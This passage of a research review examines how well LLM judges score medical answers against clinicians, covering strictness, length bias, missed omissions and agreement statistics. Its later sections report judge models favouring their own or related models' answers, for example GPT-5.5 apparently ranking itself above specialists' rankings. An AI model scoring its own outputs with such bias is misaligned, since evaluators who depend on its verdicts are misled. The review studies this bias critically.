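The strictness comes from the judge's standard, not from random variation between runs. When each judge scored the same three diagnoses 30 times, the standard deviation of its scores for the main diagnosis was 0.26 for o3, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.47 for Opus. Variation of that size can occasionally change a score by a point, but it cannot explain an average shift of a whole point over 330 diagnoses.

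### Dangerous diagnoses that a judge scores as safe

Overrating safety can be much more harmful than underrating it. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for patient safety and another evaluator scored it at least 3 points higher. The rate was 3.2% for o3, 5.3% for Opus, 7.4% for Gemini and 16.7% for the second panels.

The judges' rates correspond to 3, 5 and 7 errors among about 95 dangerous diagnoses. The second panels scored only 30 diagnoses in all, and their rate corresponds to 2 errors among 12 dangerous ones, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Rouillard and colleagues estimate a 96.3% probability that the judges' rate is lower than the second panels', but this compares the judges on the full set of dangerous diagnoses with the panels on a small subset.

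Strictness by itself also lowers the severe error rate. A judge that scores a point lower than the panels is less likely to score a diagnosis 3 points too high, and a judge that gave every diagnosis a 1 would make no severe errors. The rate doesn't count safe diagnoses that a judge scores as dangerous. If an evaluator raised the judges' scores to match the panels' average, the rate would probably rise.

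Some of the severe errors were not really the judges' fault. In one case, the first panel gave a low safety score because it thought the model had missed tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the model's list. In another, the right treatment depended on a stroke patient's age, which the judges did not know. A third case does look like the judges' failure. Their explanations focused on the model's correct final diagnosis, while the panel worried about the harm that the wrong diagnoses at admission could have caused.

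### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

In Rwanda, some LLM judges were too strict and others too lenient. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions that community health workers had written as requests for clinical advice. Local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six Rwandan clinicians, most with three years' experience, scored the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They worked in two groups and discussed any scores more than a point apart.

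Five judges then scored the answers. Their prompt included the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers. Williams and colleagues treated a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and Gemini too lenient on eight. Across all criteria, GPT-5's odds of giving an answer a higher score were a third of the clinicians' odds, while Gemini's were nearly six times the clinicians' odds. Claude was not consistently harsh or lenient.

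Equivalence here means only that the judges were about as lenient as the clinicians, because it compares average scores. The judges often disagreed with the clinicians about individual answers. The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between pairs of judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Kendall's rank correlation followed the same pattern, at 0.51, 0.37 and 0.24. The clinicians' discussions probably raised their agreement with one another.

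Judges may have ranked answers differently from the clinicians partly because they preferred longer answers. With each standard increase in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for both clinicians and GPT-5, but by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini, despite the instruction about length. Four of the five judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content. Claude came closest to the clinicians on average, but if it overrates long answers and underrates short ones, those errors offset each other in its average.

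All the judges failed on one criterion, potential for demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw bias in some of them. Because the judges' scores barely varied, converting them to another scale could not reveal which answers were biased.

Four of the five judges scored further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English. The gap between the judge's average and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude, although Gemini's change could be due to chance. For GPT-OSS, the gap shrank by 0.13 points. Language is not the only difference between the two sets, because the clinicians scored answers to different questions in each language, 108 in Kinyarwanda and 416 in English, and one of the answering models could not write Kinyarwanda. Judges do not always do badly outside English.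 *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found a kappa of 0.694 for the best judge, compared with 0.709 for physicians.

These results look much worse than HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as a second physician did. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rubrics. HealthBench graders judge whether an answer meets a specific criterion, while graders in the Rwandan study score broad qualities such as logical reasoning from 1 to 5. The tests also differed, since HealthBench measured agreement on individual verdicts and the Rwandan study compared averages.

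### Weak correlation near the top of the scale

Correlations were weakest in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage. It evaluated two AI tools that ask patients about their symptoms and advise them how urgently to seek care. One uses a language model for the whole conversation, and the other uses a statistical model and fixed yes-or-no questions. Each tool handled 40 simulated patients, and two critical care clinicians scored the results from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities, including diagnosis, clarity and completeness.

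GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same results. Heerschap and colleagues summarised each judge's agreement with the clinicians as the average absolute Spearman correlation. This ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative, so a judge that ranked the cases in exactly the reverse order would score a perfect 1. The table also gives the ordinary averages, calculated from the published correlations for the 12 qualities both judges scored.

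| Tool | GPT-5.2, absolute | GPT-5.2, ordinary | Claude, absolute | Claude, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Fixed questions | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Fixed questions, with clinicians' reference answers | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The absolute figures are not far above chance. With only 40 cases, random scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.13, because positive and negative correlations don't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged.

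However, the clinicians' scores for the conversational tool varied little on most qualities, averaging between 5.76 and 5.98 out of 6 on ten of the 13. On clarity, for example, nearly every case got a 6, so the correlation depends on a handful of 5s. The judges' scores correlated better with the clinicians' on qualities where the clinicians' scores varied more. For the conversational tool, GPT-5.2's correlation with the clinicians was 0.54 for diagnosis and 0.49 for whether the tool had asked enough questions. Claude's were 0.62 and 0.57.

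Giving the judges a reference answer helped most when they scored advice on how urgently to seek care. GPT-5.2's correlation on this quality rose from 0.31 to 0.73, and Claude's from 0.38 to 0.50. But the same two clinicians wrote the references and scored the cases, so the gains may reflect these clinicians' preferences rather than a more general standard.

Both judges also gave lower scores than the clinicians. For the conversational tool, the clinicians averaged 5.75 and Claude 4.51. Heerschap and colleagues report two averages for GPT-5.2 on the same cases, 4.54 and 4.15, without explaining the difference.

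Despite the weak correlations, the judges agreed with the clinicians about which tool was better. Claude scored the conversational tool higher in 38 of 40 cases. Both judges appeared to make the same mistake on medical jargon, where they preferred the tool with fixed questions, whereas the clinicians and two non-clinicians who scored the conversations all preferred the conversational tool, on average. The clinicians knew which tool they were scoring, which may have widened the gap between the tools.

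### When order is enough

An evaluator can use a judge to choose between two systems even if both averages are a point too low, as long as the better system gets the higher one. But the scores themselves must be accurate if the evaluator wants to decide whether a system is good enough to release, or to compare its score with one from another judge or a physician. A hospital that required a safety score of 4 and used one of the three judges without correcting its scores would reject many diagnoses that the South African panels accepted.

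Many medical studies report only one of these two kinds of agreement. Li and colleagues found 13 healthcare studies that reported the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores. The median correlation was 0.69, and the range was 0.40 to 0.94. These correlations don't measure leniency. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of judges outside medicine, therefore first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, then uses kappa to check whether the judge gives the same scores as people.

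A judge can also rank systems correctly when it is unreliable on single answers. Without its shift, Opus's typical error on a South African diagnosis was about 1.1 points. If these errors were independent, averaging over 50 diagnoses would reduce the error to about 0.16 points (1.1/√50), so a half-point difference between two systems would usually be visible. The three judges' combined scores ranked the AI models and the treating doctors in nearly the same order as the panels, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 before any correction. Outside medicine, *Judging the Judges* (2025) found that language models labelling search results as relevant or not mostly agreed on which search systems were better but differed more on individual labels.

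Averaging does not remove a bias that differs between systems. The Rwandan results suggest that such biases are common, because a judge that gives higher scores to long answers will also favour a system that writes them.

To select individual answers for physicians to read, a judge must rank single answers correctly, so averaging does not help. The South African judges' safety scores had correlations of about 0.5 with the panels' scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, physicians who read only the fifth of answers that such a judge scored lowest on safety would see a little under half of the panel's lowest-scoring fifth, compared with 20% if the answers were picked at random.

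## Tests of whether a judge catches bad answers

A judge that selects answers for physicians to read must separate the bad ones from the rest. The most direct test is to give the judge answers that physicians have already marked as wrong, incomplete or harmful, and measure the share it fails, called recall. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers that the judge also fails.

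Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six judges on AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated patient-record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct runs, each with a single error such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs whose final answer was unchanged no more often. Their recall of just over half therefore did not show that they could detect these errors. When they also saw the agent's actions and the system's responses, false alarms fell to 7%, and they flagged those faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals.

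A judge can also achieve high recall by flagging too many answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to flag answers that commit to a diagnosis or treatment without enough information. Measured against the verdicts of physicians who did not know which model had written each answer, the judge caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 45% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 answers were unsafe, it would flag about 50, and about 40 of those would be safe. The 45% rate cannot hold for all answers, because GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of those that models wrote when told to hold back if evidence was missing. Two of the three sets that physicians reviewed deliberately included many difficult cases.

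### Four judges that knew the right diagnosis

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested judges only on failures. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the diagnosis, the reasoning about alternatives and the clarity of the writing. Ajmal and colleagues then gave four judges 142 failures, which the panel had scored 0.25 or lower, along with the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis.

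The Hallucination Approval Rate is the share of these failures that a judge scores 0.75 or higher. Despite the name, the failures include weak reasoning and poor communication as well as false statements.

| Judge | Failures approved | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% (68 of 142) | Approved 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of faulty reasoning about alternatives |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% (80 of 141) | Strictest on reasoning (33.3% approved), but approved every communication failure |
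| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% (126 of 142) | Compressed most scores into the passing range and approved 81.0% of wrong diagnoses |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 100% (138 of 138) | Approved everything on nearly all qualities, often with full marks |

In one case the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of it, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The panel scored the diagnosis 0, but the judges scored it 1 even though they had been given the correct diagnosis.

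Ajmal and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's 97.0% to its preference for fluent, well-organised text. Another possible explanation is that the prompt gives the judge the correct diagnosis but no reference for the reasoning, which it must assess from its own medical knowledge. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Each of these rates also covers only part of the 142 failures.

The approval rate also depends on both how lenient a judge is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. A judge that gave every failure 0.75 and every good answer 1.0 would separate them perfectly (an AUC of 1) but have an approval rate of 100%. A judge that failed every answer would have a perfect approval rate of 0%. Ajmal and colleagues report no approval rates for good answers, so their results show that these judges are unsafe with a pass mark of 0.75, but not whether a different pass mark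 would help.

These judges are also small or older, as three have 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The larger models that Ren tested for MAM-AI marked 18% to 55% of unmet criteria as met, which is lower but still high.

### A German audit of three judging formats

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight judges, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, with clinicians on German summaries and patient letters from University Hospital Essen. Each judge ran with a plain prompt, with the rules from the clinicians' training manual, and with scored examples. A fourth set-up took the majority vote of three judges. The study did not test question answering, so its results apply there only as far as the judging tasks are alike.

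Pakull and colleagues chose one well-aligned judge for each format to see what would change if it replaced the experts. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with examples for scores and pairs, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct with rules for errors.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 710 sections of letters explaining treatment advice to cancer patients | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |
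| Scores, mostly from 1 to 5 | 202 summaries of medical reports and nursing records | 57.2% of scores moved to another category | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |

In the pass-or-fail task, a section of a letter counted as faulty if either of two oncologists had marked a major or critical error in it. Recall ranged from 0.13 for MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, to 0.90 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both with the rules prompt. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering caught fewer faulty sections with the same prompt (0.62), but a larger share of its flags were correct.

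Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the highest recall of the judges but the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists. Pakull and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive than kappa to rare labels. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 0.517, while the median across judges and prompts was about 0.84.

The width of the recall intervals suggests that roughly 90 of the 710 sections were faulty. If so, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's AC1 of 0.517 means that it also flagged about a third of the sound sections. A judge that never flagged anything would have an AC1 of about 0.86, slightly above the median, so an evaluator who chose by AC1 could pick a judge that finds almost no errors. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's recall of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of about a third give a d′ of about 1.7, close to the best of the MAM-AI judges, so much of its high recall comes from a strict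 threshold.

On the graded scores, the selected judge mostly erred in one direction for each criterion. It scored the report summaries 1.31 points too high for brevity and 0.66 too high for accuracy, and the nursing summaries 1.05 points too low for thoroughness. For usefulness, it was too generous with reports and too strict with nursing summaries. A correction would therefore have to be specific to the criterion and the type of text. The 57.2% also counts one-point differences, and Pakull and colleagues give no matching figure for how often a single clinician's score differs from the panel's.

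Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged most from the experts on the items where the experts agreed most with one another. They interpret this as regression to the middle, meaning that a judge gives average scores to texts that experts consider clearly good or clearly bad. That would be a serious fault, because these are the easiest texts to judge.

However, much of the pattern may come from the measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores. If two experts give a text 3, two give it 4, and the judge gives it 4, the divergence is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all four experts give it 5 and the judge gives it 4, the divergence is 1, although the judge is only one point off. Pakull and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is stricter where experts agree. The average distance between the judge's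 score and the experts' median showed the opposite pattern, falling slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

Judges were least reliable when they chose between discharge summaries. The clinicians preferred the human-written text in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The selected judge preferred the model-written text in 33.7% and never called a tie. All six judges changed some verdicts when the order of the two texts changed, from 17% of items for the most consistent judge to 34% for MedGemma-27B. These changes favoured the model-written text more often than the human-written one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote the model summaries, but other judges favoured them more strongly than Qwen did, so self-recognition can't be the main reason for the preference.

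### Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions are harder to judge than wrong statements because the answer contains no statement to check. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can distinguish complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. The judges were two general models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Mini, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model derived from Llama.

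Each judge used three rubrics: a 3-point scale for whether the answer left out anything clinically significant, a 5-point scale based on how much harm an omission could cause, and a checklist of points specific to the question. For the first two, DeLucia and colleagues also tried longer prompts with three or ten scored examples and instructions to search for missing information step by step.

The answers came from two datasets. The first, *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), has 540 chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians wrote the questions and marked the answers, 34% of which had an omission that they rated worse than mild. The second has 1,281 HealthBench conversations, each with the benchmark's "ideal" answer.

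Judges gave complete and incomplete answers nearly the same distribution of scores. Their AUC for telling them apart (0.5 is chance) was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judge would save them almost no work. The medical model did no better than the general-purpose Llama.

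The F1 scores look much better than the AUCs, but a judge could get similar scores by calling every answer incomplete. With the 5-point rubric and examples, GPT-5 Mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 for finding incomplete HealthBench answers. Calling every answer incomplete would score 0.87, because 77% of them were incomplete. On MedExpert, the best F1 score was 0.52, and calling every answer incomplete would score 0.51.

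DeLucia and colleagues conclude that examples shift a judge's threshold without improving its discrimination. This holds for most combinations, but Llama with the 3-point rubric is a clear exception. Without examples, it found only 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers because it gave almost every answer a passing score. With examples, it found 47%, and the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Nearly identical scores produce ties, which keep the AUC near 0.5 even if the model can tell some of the answers apart. For GPT-5 Mini, which already used more of the scale, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with examples.

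Judges and clinicians also often gave different reasons for the same verdict. When both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2% and none in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's concern was that it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's comments were that it did not explain when to stop exercising or which conditions make lifting unsafe. Revising the answer based on those comments would not address the clinician's concern.

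GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the three judges, sorted these reasons into categories, guided by a few cases that two of the researchers had labelled. The study also did not compare two clinicians with each other. Bologna and colleagues found that physicians disagree about omissions as well, so a match of 24.6% may be closer to the human level than it appears.

### Whether the judge or the label is at fault

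A low AUC can mean that the judge cannot tell good answers from bad, or that the labels do not reliably say which answers are bad. If the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the judge's scores, the two effects combine in a simple way:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Here a and b are the shares of "complete" and "incomplete" labels, respectively, that are wrong. If both are 20%, a perfect judge has a measured AUC of only 0.80, and a judge with a true AUC of 0.85 has a measured AUC of 0.71.

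"Complete" is a vague label, so labelers probably make many mistakes. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians who assessed whether whole answers communicated risks agreed with a kappa of 0.24. If the two labels are equally common, this means each physician is right about 75% of the time, which limits even a perfect judge to an AUC of about 0.75. With labels this poor, the best AUC on MedExpert, 0.56, would correspond to a true AUC of 0.62, and the best on HealthBench, 0.66, to 0.82. Vague labels could therefore explain much of the poor result on HealthBench, but the judges would still be weak on MedExpert.

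Another problem with the HealthBench labels is that they are GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether the ideal answer meets at least 75% of the physicians' criteria, with every criterion weighted equally. (An appendix instead defines a complete answer as one that meets all of them.) Since 77% of the answers supplied as ideal fail, an "incomplete" label does not mean that an answer is unsafe. Judges that used the same criteria as a checklist reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result as circular because it largely measures agreement with GPT-4.1 on the same list. The other judges did not see the criteria and had to guess them.

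MedExpert's labels may also miss errors that judges find. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts reviewed sections of MedExpert answers on which a judge and the dataset disagreed. They found errors in 78% of the sections that only the judge had flagged. These were factual errors rather than omissions, and the review covered only disagreements, so it doesn't show how common missed errors are overall. But if the omission labels also miss errors, some of the judges' apparent false alarms were correct, and their true AUC is higher than the formula gives.

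Creating the omissions deliberately is the clearest way to rule out bad labels. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed a known fact from some medical consultation notes and added or altered a statement in others, then compared judges' scores for each flawed note and its correct original. Eight judge designs based on one GPT-family model ranked the original higher in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, counting ties as half, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions. On single notes, without the original for comparison, the AUC for omissions was 0.50 to 0.58. The best design reached 0.81 on wrong statements that physicians had labelled in a separate dataset.

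The labels here were certain, so the weak result on omissions is due to the judges and how they were used. Fox and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning, and a Gemini-family judge did somewhat better on single notes. A different prompt helped more. When told to list the facts in the consultation transcript first and then look for each one in the note, the judge caught 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight original designs. Fox works at Composo, whose own evaluation judge was among those tested, so an independent replication would be useful. An answer to a patient's question has no transcript, so a reference answer or a list of criteria would have to supply the facts.

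A judge that applies every criterion on such a list correctly will still miss an error that no criterion covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, researchers inserted single errors into a model's answers to HealthBench questions. Clinical reviewers said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original and faulty answers most often received identical scores, and the AUC for telling them apart was 0.599. Two other grader models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, gave similar results, so a better judge would not solve the problem. Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which reviewers agreed were serious, were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

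The researchers then checked each claim in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores against web search results. This check marked the inserted error as unsupported in about 78% of the pairs. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers.

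## Judges choosing between answers, and scoring their own

A judge that picks the better of two answers cannot be too lenient or too strict, but it can still favour one system, most likely its own. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own or its maker's answers higher than other raters do. Subtracting a constant from all of a judge's scores does not remove this bias, because the bias raises only one system's scores and can change which system ranks first.

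### Specialists and judges on the same pairs of answers

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence and three general models with web search answered the questions. Then 149 US physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty, judging which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, completeness and verifiability (how easy the answer is to check).

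The table gives each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, for the physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
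| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part, although none of the researchers works for it. About half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account. Its lead on accuracy was smaller among those without one (23 points, against 34 among those with one) and on a set of HealthBench questions (14 points), but it came first on every quality in both. The specialists' first and last places are therefore fairly secure, but the middle is less so, since Claude and Gemini are 0.6 points apart on accuracy. Two physicians comparing the same pair of answers also agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on verifiability.

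Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 then judged the same pairs on the same five qualities, without a reference answer. Feng and colleagues report that the judges mostly agreed with the specialists about which system was best but differed on the other ranks.

### How self-preference moves Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

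tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 on average for a random order. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs. The published average of tau over the five qualities determines how many of the 30 pairs each judge put in the specialists' order. The last column shows what tau would be if a judge copied the specialists' ranking but moved its own answers to first place.

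| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, of 30 | Tau if only its own rank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 | 0.40 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 | 0.00 |

Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's negative tau to its strong self-preference, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Self-preference explains much of the result, but it cannot take tau below 0 on its own. The specialists ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, so moving it to first place reverses three of the six pairs on each quality and lowers tau from 1 to 0. GPT-5.5 reversed 18 of the 30 pairs, and only 15 of the 30 involve its own answers, so it also disagreed with the specialists about the other three systems. It also cannot have ranked OpenEvidence first on all five qualities, because that would leave at most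 15 pairs to reverse. The same is true of the combined judges, who reversed 16.

The tau values in the last column are also a poor way to compare how much the judges favour themselves. Three judges that all ranked themselves first would get quite different values, because the specialists ranked Gemini second on most qualities, Claude third and GPT-5.5 last. The actual values fall in the same order. GPT-5.5 may well be the most biased of the three, but a fairer test would leave out each judge's own answers and compute tau on the other three systems.

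A model that writes briefly may also rate brief answers highly, and would then show self-preference without recognising its own writing. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. On accuracy, the specialists' win difference for GPT-5.5 was −23 points when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer.

The judges' win differences were more extreme than the specialists', which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. The judges' instructions probably contributed, since they told the models to use the full scale and to keep ties for answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable". Ties pull a win difference towards zero. On accuracy, the specialists preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest about equal, so OpenEvidence led by 30 points. Splitting the ties in the same proportion would raise that margin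 to 51 points without changing which system is better. A large margin from a judge therefore doesn't show a large difference in quality.

### Ten physicians and nine judges on German exam questions

Philipp and colleagues tested self-preference on single answers instead of pairs. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question is a sentence with one gap, which five language models filled, usually with a word or a short term. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect. All ten marked the answers to a core of 200 questions. Two marked the answers to each of the other questions, and the tenth physician added a vote where they had no majority. Nine models, including the five that had written the answers, then judged all 19,000.

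On the core questions, the average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The second figure is the fairer benchmark because the judges were also compared with a majority. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 (95% interval 0.619 to 0.754). GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 0.616, about equal to the average between two physicians but well below 0.709. The two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.444 and 0.327.

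These are good results for the strongest judge, but the task was easier than judging a free-text reply to a patient. The answers were one word long, so the judge did not have to look for mistakes in several paragraphs of text, and it could see the flashcard's answer.

Physicians and judges could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two best judges never did. The two weakest judges abstained most, on 4.2% and 6.4%, but Qwen3-4B did so most often on the easiest questions. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a judge's abstentions to identify doubtful cases for a physician to review.

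Abstentions also slightly affect the comparison of kappas. Each physician's kappa is calculated without the answers that physician felt unable to mark. Gemini 3 Flash could also have abstained, but it marked every answer.

### Separating self-preference from quality and leniency

A judge may pass more of its own answers than another model's simply because its own are better. Philipp and colleagues controlled for this with a paired design. For each answer a model wrote, they took the model's own verdict as judge (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and subtracted the average verdict of the judges from other model families on the same answer. They then averaged these differences over all the model's answers. Both numbers concern the same text, so the quality of the answer cancels out.

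Four of the five models passed more of their own answers than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed 4.4 points fewer. When judges marked a different model from their own family, they also passed more answers than the outside judges in five of six cases, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Gaps of this size can affect a ranking, since the best answering model by the physicians' marks (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66.0% correct) was 9.4 points ahead of the second (GPT-5 Nano, 56.6%).

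The design does not remove the judge's general leniency. Suppose a judge passes 60 of its own 100 answers and the outside judges pass 50 of them on average. The difference is 10 points. If the same judge also passes 10 points more of everyone else's answers than the outsiders do, it is a lenient judge with no self-preference at all. To separate the two, subtract one difference from the other:

self-preference = (judge − outsiders, on its own answers) − (judge − outsiders, on other models' answers)

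Philipp and colleagues report only the first term, so some of the 7.9 to 16.3 points they report may reflect leniency, and the negative figure for Qwen3-4B may reflect strictness. The judges differ enough in other respects that this is a real concern. The physicians marked every answer, so comparing each judge's scores with theirs, both on the judge's own answers and on other models' answers, would show whether leniency or strictness explains these figures.

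If the preference is real, writing style is an unlikely cause, because a single medical term has almost no style. It is more plausible that the model makes the same mistake when answering and when judging. A model that wrongly treats a certain drug as the first choice will fill the gap with that drug and later accept it as correct.

### French answers and the model that wrote them

In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2026), Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues had five small models answer 100 French medical questions. A physician marked whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to a reference answer, and five judges did the same, given the question, the reference and the answer. A second clinician marked only ten of the answers and agreed with the physician on nine.

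The table shows how many of each model's 100 answers the physician and each judge accepted, calculated from the published precision and recall. The two "tuned" models had extra medical training and wrote much shorter answers.

| Answers by | Average length (characters) | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B | MedGemma-27B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 | 99 |
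| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 | 94 |
| Tuned Llama-13B | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 68 |
| Tuned Qwen-4B | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 50 |
| All 500 | – | 150 | 63 | 101 | 130 | 207 | 409 |

The judges differ widely in strictness. GPT-5.1 accepted 63 answers, while Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, accepted 409. The four larger judges are much closer in discrimination, with a d′ of 1.1 to 1.3, but their strictness, measured by c, ranges from 0.0 for MedGemma to 1.1 for GPT-5.1. MedGemma has the highest F1 score for "equivalent" (0.605) and GPT-5.1 the lowest of the four (0.451), mainly because GPT-5.1 is stricter.

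Agreement with the physician also depended on which model wrote the answer. The physician accepted nearly twice as many answers from the tuned Llama as from the tuned Qwen. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted slightly fewer from Llama than from Qwen, so either judge would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Belmadani and colleagues suggest that these two judges reject concise answers. Gemini's results fit that explanation, since it accepted 24% of the tuned Llama's good answers and 41% to 54% of those from the three long-winded models. GPT-5.1 accepted 28% of the tuned Llama's good answers, about the same as for Gemma-3-4B (29%) and MedGemma-4B (26%), so brevity does not explain its rejections.

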